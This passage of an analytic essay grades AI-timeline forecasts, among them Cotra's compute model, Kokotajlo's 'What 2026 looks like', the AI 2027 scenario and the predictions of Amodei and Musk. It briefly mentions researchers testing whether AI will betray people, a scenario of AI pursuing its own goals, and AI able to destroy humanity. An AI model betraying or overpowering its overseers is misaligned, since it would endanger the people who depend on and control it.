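3. For each year, calculate the probability that the project can afford enough.

The resulting median was near 2050, but it depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows in the second step. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy twice as many calculations every two and a half years, that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years, and that after 2025 the budget for the largest training run would double every two years. Together, these assumptions make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. The recent estimates described earlier put the actual rate at 17- or 18-fold a year.

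A simplified example shows how much the growth rate matters, even when the estimate of the computing power needed stays the same. Suppose a transformative AI needs 10³⁵ calculations and a company can afford the equivalent of 10²⁷ in 2025, a gap of eight factors of ten. If the amount it can afford grows 2.5-fold a year, the company gains 0.4 factors of ten each year and reaches 10³⁵ in 2045. If the amount grows 17-fold a year, the company gains 1.23 a year and gets there in 2031 or 2032, provided that it can keep up that pace.

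Some of Cotra's inputs were too cautious, but her forecast of training costs was close. She expected a training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and Grok 4's would have cost about that much at cloud prices. Her largest error was about how fast algorithms would improve. Over six years, their efficiency improves about fivefold if it doubles every two and a half years, but more than 1,800-fold if it improves 3.5-fold a year.

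In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She had come to think that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, and that developers might not need to train it on very long tasks. By 2026 she expected that within about five years AI would do better research without people than with them. She still sometimes underestimated progress. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, her mid-January forecast for the time horizon on software tasks already seemed clearly too low by early March. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She later thought this prediction had failed too, though on a closer look the result was more ambiguous.

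### Whether the model misled funders

In 2026 Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy and much of the effective altruism movement had held badly mistaken views about AI, and that these views had determined who got funding. His main examples were Cotra's thirty-year median for timelines and, for danger, a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. In his view, groups with shorter timelines had to argue on those terms to get funding.

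He asked for evidence against this, specifically that someone with much shorter timelines and much greater fear of AI had been able to direct substantial funding before ChatGPT. He did not consider it enough that people at Open Philanthropy had disagreed with Cotra in private, or that public statements allowed a 10% chance of AGI by 2036.

The replies were strongest on his claim about Oxford, where much of the movement's thinking took place. In 2017, staff at the university's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a curve showing when they expected AGI. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value, 2034, looks better today than most of the forecasts in the table above. Toby Ord's median that year was about fifteen years away, and he later put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10%.

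So it is wrong to say that the Oxford group as a whole expected a long wait. But the replies do not settle the argument about funding. One person recalled that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra forecast in her report, but this is an impression of what they believed, and Yudkowsky was asking what they funded. Grant records and internal memos would be better evidence than memories of conversations.

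It is also too early to call Cotra's median wrong, because transformative AI has not arrived. A fairer criticism is that an elaborate model gave a precise-looking answer that depended on a few uncertain growth rates. Someone deciding how to spend money in 2020 would have done better to ask what to do if those rates were much higher. But Cotra's forecast was not unusually late. Two years later, the median AI researcher's date for machines that could do every task was still 2060.

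### The forecasts of 2025

By 2025 forecasters had seen several years of such surprises, but they mostly underestimated AI again. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and that AI experts did somewhat better. He had been more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, but AI still far exceeded two of his forecasts.

One of Todd's forecasts was for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. He expected AI to score 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, AI's score at the end of 2025 was already more than double what he expected for the end of 2026.

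Todd did better on time horizons. Most forecasters expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours at the end of 2026, but AI reached that in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which still looked about right in October. His revenue forecast may have been too high, with a median of $225 billion a year for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

Todd blames his early misses partly on forecasting between two trends. At the start of 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to the older pace, so he often forecast something in between. The faster trend continued. His approach was reasonable given that uncertainty. Because these few forecasts all depended on one trend, they are weak evidence that people will underestimate AI again next year.

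Forecasters often underestimate AI progress, but some one-year forecasts for 2025 were very accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of such forecasts by the website AI Digest. Respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% and the result was 40.7%, though their forecasts were too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that nearly all of LEAP's longer-term forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies have warned about. Disagreement among the panel's experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. In *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gives a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes every human software engineer, and a 28%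 chance of slow progress. A reader objected that this summary misreports the experts' answers, so the percentages may not be ordinary probabilities that each scenario will happen.

### Growth and jobs

Forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Most of the forecasters Todd looked at expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by late 2026, and he says there has been none. In March 2025 he wrote that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". If anything, Metaculus users slightly overestimated economic indicators.

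Use of AI at work lies somewhere in between. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The median LEAP expert expects AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. Reaching that from 5.7% would take growth of about 26% a year, which is much slower than the growth of AI revenue.

This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption takes time. People who expected AI to do very well on tests but change the economy slowly have been right about both so far. The evidence is weaker for the next few years, because a fast-growing quantity can stay small for a long time. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, about 0.3% of US output. If that tripled every year, it would equal nearly 3% after two years and more than 8% after three, and forecasters who had correctly expected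 no visible effect would have very little warning.

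## How the short-timeline forecasters' own predictions fared

People who expected dangerous AI soon also made predictions for specific dates, many of which have now passed. Daniel Kokotajlo's predictions are the easiest to check, because he has twice described the coming years in enough detail that any errors would be clear.

### What 2026 Looks Like

In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo (2021) published *What 2026 looks like*, a story covering each year from 2022 to 2026. He wrote each year's entry as if the earlier entries had come true. He expected events to diverge from the story quickly, and challenged anyone who held that against him to produce a story from 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate.

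*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by a forum contributor, splits the forecast's first three years into 35 predictions and grades each one. Collier went through all five years with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). The table gives the 2025 grades and some of the main predictions that did and did not come true.

| Year | Right, partly right, wrong | Came true | Did not come true |
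|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7, 1, 1 | Developers turn large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | The big companies' leading models all handle images and video |
| 2023 | 5, 4, 1 | Excitement soars, and revenue covers the cost of training | Training the largest models takes a whole year |
| 2024 | 7, 4, 5 | The US and China fight over chips, and AI has no visible effect on economic growth | Excitement fades, the chip shortage eases and AI propaganda floods politics |
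| 2025 | Not graded | Models give better answers by running for longer, and researchers set traps to see whether AI will betray people | AI learns to act on its own by playing the board game Diplomacy |
| 2026 | Not graded | AI assistants do serious paid work, chips are scarce and economic growth is about normal | Assistants play video games with their users, and the internet splits into political territories |

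In total, 19 predictions were right, nine partly right and seven wrong. The share of wrong predictions rose from one in nine for 2022 to almost a third for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on those for the year before.

These grades are rough, because the grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition and changed several after hearing from Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. The grader listed Kokotajlo's prediction that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 among his most impressive, while Collier counted it as a miss. Some events came earlier than Kokotajlo expected. *Introducing AI 2027* notes that American chip controls and a strong Diplomacy-playing AI arrived in 2022, whereas he had predicted them for 2024 and 2025.

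Kokotajlo was much better at predicting technology than society. He foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots, that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves before answering, and that developers would build agents out of these chatbots. He told Collier that he had just asked what the obvious next step was, and that he was lucky to get the exact years right. But he also expected AI-written persuasion to divide Americans so badly that, by 2026, conservative Christians would have their own email, social network and payment system. He thinks hidden propaganda could be having a large effect that nobody can measure, but he accepts that he basically got this prediction wrong.

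His mistakes about AI itself were mostly underestimates. The 2025 grader thought he had underestimated the models, and he wrongly predicted that the number of chatbot users would level off in 2024. So his record doesn't support the common suspicion that people with short timelines are just misled by hype.

"What 2026 Looks Like" is much weaker evidence that AI will soon be dangerous, because the story stops before anything dangerous happens. Kokotajlo had planned to continue it until it reached "singularity/extinction/utopia", and his median date for AGI at the time was 2029. Someone who expected AGI in 2050 could have accepted nearly everything he wrote about 2022 to 2026. People also remember the essay partly because its predictions did well, and few would grade a forgotten essay whose predictions had done badly.

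Collier asked Kokotajlo how much this success should raise people's trust in *AI 2027*, and he replied, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the 2021 essay but many more changes in technology.

### Grading AI 2027

It would be unfair to mark *AI 2027* wrong for every detail that fails to come true. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team tried to make the broad outline as likely as possible but had to fill in details they thought improbable. For example, they gave the particular goals of the scenario's AI perhaps a 10 or 20% chance of being right.

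Lifland and Kokotajlo therefore mostly measured pace in their February 2026 review. A pace of 100% means events are on the scenario's schedule, and 50% means they are taking twice as long. The table shows some of their comparisons and a later one from Todd for September 2026.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
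| An AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Top company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading American company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Top company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The scenario's worst miss was on SWE-bench. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, and it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Revenue exceeded the forecast, and by September 2026 Anthropic was earning 1.7 times what the scenario had predicted for its leading company.

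Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%, averaging the results by category. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gives a higher figure, 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category average because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what companies will achieve with it.

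By August 2026 the group had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, which, according to Todd, makes *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Some of the rise may be due to a change in what the group counted. It had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the missed SWE-bench prediction, but also the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had gone fairly well.

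The scenario's political predictions for 2026 were less accurate. By the middle of that year, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, as it does in the scenario. The leading companies were also easier to hack than the fictional OpenBrain. The scenario predicted that the public would think more about AI, but a survey showed no increase. The group called this prediction its biggest error.

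In the scenario, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence over the course of 2027, or roughly 21 to 33 months after publication in April 2025. Dividing those two figures by the pace shows what a steady delay would do to the dates:

| Pace | Start of the climb to superintelligence | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
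| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

Even at a 70% pace, superintelligence would come just before April 2029, when the 2022 LessWrong forecast's period ends. But the pace probably won't stay constant. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly later in the decade, which moved their forecast of the climb to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

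Naam (2026) is harsher about the scenario. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the scenario's task lengths with those OpenAI and Google have measured on real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's tasks are more than 110 times as long as those AI could do at either company. At OpenAI, the gap widened between June and October.

This comparison is partly unfair, because the scenario's figures were for tidy tasks like METR's, on which AI does much better than on everyday work. Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that an error had made the curve in their first published graph too steep. Progress on METR's tasks was 66% as fast as on that graph, but 104% as fast as in a typical run of the model behind it. Still, Naam's measure is more important, because a company can automate its research only if AI can do real research, not just tidy tasks. On that measure,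 the scenario looks far too fast.

Most of the scenario's predictions that can be checked so far are about ordinary growth. Its unusual claims begin in 2027, when automated research is supposed to compress years of progress into months. FutureSearch, which contributed forecasts to the scenario, expected a takeoff driven by AI research to take much longer. One reason was that Anthropic, the company that seemed most eager to speed up its own research, was also the most likely to slow down if its models became risky.

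### How the authors' dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published its authors' median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, going back to 2018. It uses "AGI" to mean what it calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Some of the early dates are reconstructions. For example, Kokotajlo's 2070 date is based on a 30% chance he once gave of something similar by 2040.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
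|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025. Lifland moved his after the group corrected its model and METR's trial found that AI was slowing programmers down. He moved it again when the group built a new model, published in December. Kokotajlo said that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

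In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline and now expected AI to code by itself in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Stories like this confused the most likely year with the median. They also attributed Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo, because the group's website showed results for Lifland's settings by default. But they were right that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, as his median had shifted by more than two years in nine months.

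Three months after those stories, the dates moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder, the AI that a company would keep over its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months each, so the lower requirement perhaps accounts for a third of the shift.

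The dates moved slightly earlier again in August. The group also decided that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, its published notes had implied that the forecasts allowed for delays such as government action, but some members had explicitly assumed that there would be none. The change makes it harder to compare the later dates with the earlier ones, because a forecast that rules out delays will be earlier than one that allows for them. The sharp move towards 2027 came in November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

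### Responsive or unstable

*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, written in late 2025, compares the way forecasters moved their dates later that year to kicking a can down the road. Its author asks when a reasonable adjustment becomes a repeated mistake, and doubts there is an easy answer.

A forecaster's median normally moves somewhat later as time passes, even if the forecaster has made no mistake. If the chance of AGI were the same every year, each year without it would move the median one year later. Kokotajlo's median moved later about three times as fast as that in 2025, so he had also changed his mind about the pace of AI progress. But in April he moved the date earlier, which a forecaster who was only postponing it would not have done.

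Forecasters who allow properly for new evidence can't predict the direction of their next revision, so long runs in one direction should be rare. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If earlier and later moves were equally likely, that would happen about one time in 32. This suggests Lifland was changing the forecast too little each time. Lifland recalls assuming that people who work on AI safety were biased towards early dates, which would explain the small changes.

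Forecasts can also move too much. If a consistent forecaster first gives an event probability p, the squares of all their later changes should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the answer is known. In an invented case that resembles Kokotajlo's path, a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2028, lowers this to 15% nine months later and then raises it to 50%. The squares of these two changes are 0.0625 and 0.1225. When the answer is known, the probability moves from 50% to either 0 or 100%, which adds 0.25. The total is 0.435, nearly twice the expected 0.24.

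One path like this could easily be bad luck, but a forecaster who keeps producing them is overreacting to news. The AI Futures Project has made too few forecasts of this kind to show which is true of it. The group gave its reasons each time, and the evidence had changed, so I think most of the revisions were responses to evidence. But the forecasts rely heavily on one evaluator, METR, so they jump whenever it publishes something surprising. In August, the group estimated that the speedup from AI was well behind the schedule of *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that it was five months ahead.

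Tadepalli thinks people's updates are "suspiciously asymmetric", meaning that they change their forecasts a lot after alarming news and hardly at all after reassuring news. When METR's assessment came out, some people wrote that it made them feel physically ill. But there was also reassuring evidence, such as OpenAI's survey of its researchers and Google DeepMind's recovery.

Tadepalli's charge is wrong as a description of the AI Futures Project over two years, since both authors moved their dates later in 2025 on reassuring evidence. Greenblatt also concluded in August 2025 that GPT-5 had not brought a very large jump. The charge is more plausible for November 2026, because Lifland and colleagues wanted to publish quickly given the urgency, and METR itself had warned that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli will have a much stronger case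 if the reassuring evidence holds up and the group's next forecast hardly moves.

### Amodei and Musk

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, but it was not. He later said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, but when pressed he limited this to "many teams, not uniformly, everywhere". The 2025 essay on the AI bubble calls this obfuscation, which seems fair, because he had not limited the original prediction to particular teams.

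The prediction came true at his own company, though probably late. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions that September. The share may have passed 90% earlier, but on that evidence the prediction took up to 18 months to come true instead of six. The figure covers one company that is unusually keen on AI coding, so it doesn't show that the prediction has come true for programmers in general.

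Todd's review of recent forecasts found much the same for company leaders as a group. They were almost the only people who had been too optimistic about AI, and only slightly. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually happened in six to 18 months. Their short-range claims are therefore more useful than their reputation suggests, if one allows for the delay.

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the company an internal goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 29 months away, and added that it might "totally fail". The rule multiplies that wait by one to three, which gives a date between March 2028 and early 2033, although applying the rule to longer forecasts is risky.

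Anthropic made the bolder prediction that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that this would be clearly false by the middle of that year. It suggested that AI might instead double the speed of research engineering inside AI companies and usually manage tasks that take an engineer a full day. Anthropic's prediction will probably fail, since METR found in the autumn of 2026 that AI still needed people for the most important parts of model training. Kokotajlo also thinks Amodei was too optimistic about AGI.

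Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 plausible in his essays, whose predictions have a mixed record so far. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the eight main predictions as on track, four as still open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fall away, as clearly wrong.

Elon Musk's record is much worse. Every year from about 2018 to 2025, he predicted that Tesla's cars would drive themselves, or nearly so, within about a year. If seven such predictions were independent and each had a 50% chance of coming true, the chance of all seven failing would be 1 in 128. They weren't independent, because the same unsolved problem could make them all fail. But that was a reason to change the forecast after the second or third failure, and he still predicted about a year each time. His 2024 prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by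 the end of 2025 also failed. His earlier prediction of AGI by 2029 is still open.

Musk's failed predictions are a good reason to give little weight to a date from someone who never explains why their last one was wrong. They don't discredit short timelines in general, because other forecasters used different evidence and stated their uncertainty.

### Dates that nobody stated

In 2026, during the dispute over Open Philanthropy and Cotra's median of about 2050, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had never claimed to know when AI would kill everyone.

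A critic replied that Yudkowsky had still implied a median date of 2028 to 2030 for AI able to destroy humanity. The critic pointed to Yudkowsky's bet with Bryan Caplan about the world ending by 2030 and his tweet about children who would not live to see kindergarten, which suggested about 2028. Yudkowsky had also attacked forecasts of 2050 far more often than very early ones. If AI able to destroy humanity came after 2037, which the critic thought about as likely as not, Yudkowsky's implied forecast would have done worse than Ajeya Cotra's explicit one.

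Yudkowsky answered that he had said "I don't know". He added that he had been telling people for years to stop trading timelines "as if they were astrological signs", and that he had disliked the title *AI 2027* because it would damage its authors' credibility once 2027 came.

I think the critic is right that people can imply a forecast without stating one, but the evidence for this particular date is weak. Given its interest rate, the Caplan bet could make sense for someone who put the chance of doom by 2030 well under 50%. Someone who writes a frightening tweet might think the chance is 20% or 80%. Someone who calls 2050 much too late might expect 2028 or 2038, or have no idea when it will happen.

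The cutoff of 2037 is also debatable, and the verdict depends so much on the scoring method that it deserves little weight. Counting in years, a median of 2029 is closer than one of 2050 if the AI arrives before the middle of 2039. If we instead measure how many times too long or too short each predicted wait from 2020 was, the cutoff is in 2036. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, and against that forecast the cutoff would be around 2034.

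The best way to score an unstated forecast is to ask the person, before the outcome is known, which probabilities they would accept as their own. If they refuse, a grader can try several readings of what they wrote and keep only the conclusions that hold under every reading. In Yudkowsky's case, that would leave very little beyond the conclusion that he thought the 2050 forecast was too confident and probably too late.

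The same standard limits the credit he can claim. If dangerous AI arrives in 2028, he will have been right that people relied too much on a distant date, but he won't have predicted 2028. Kokotajlo did name dates, so he can claim much more credit if he turns out to be right. His median from late 2022 until early 2025 was 2027, and that forecast will soon be tested.
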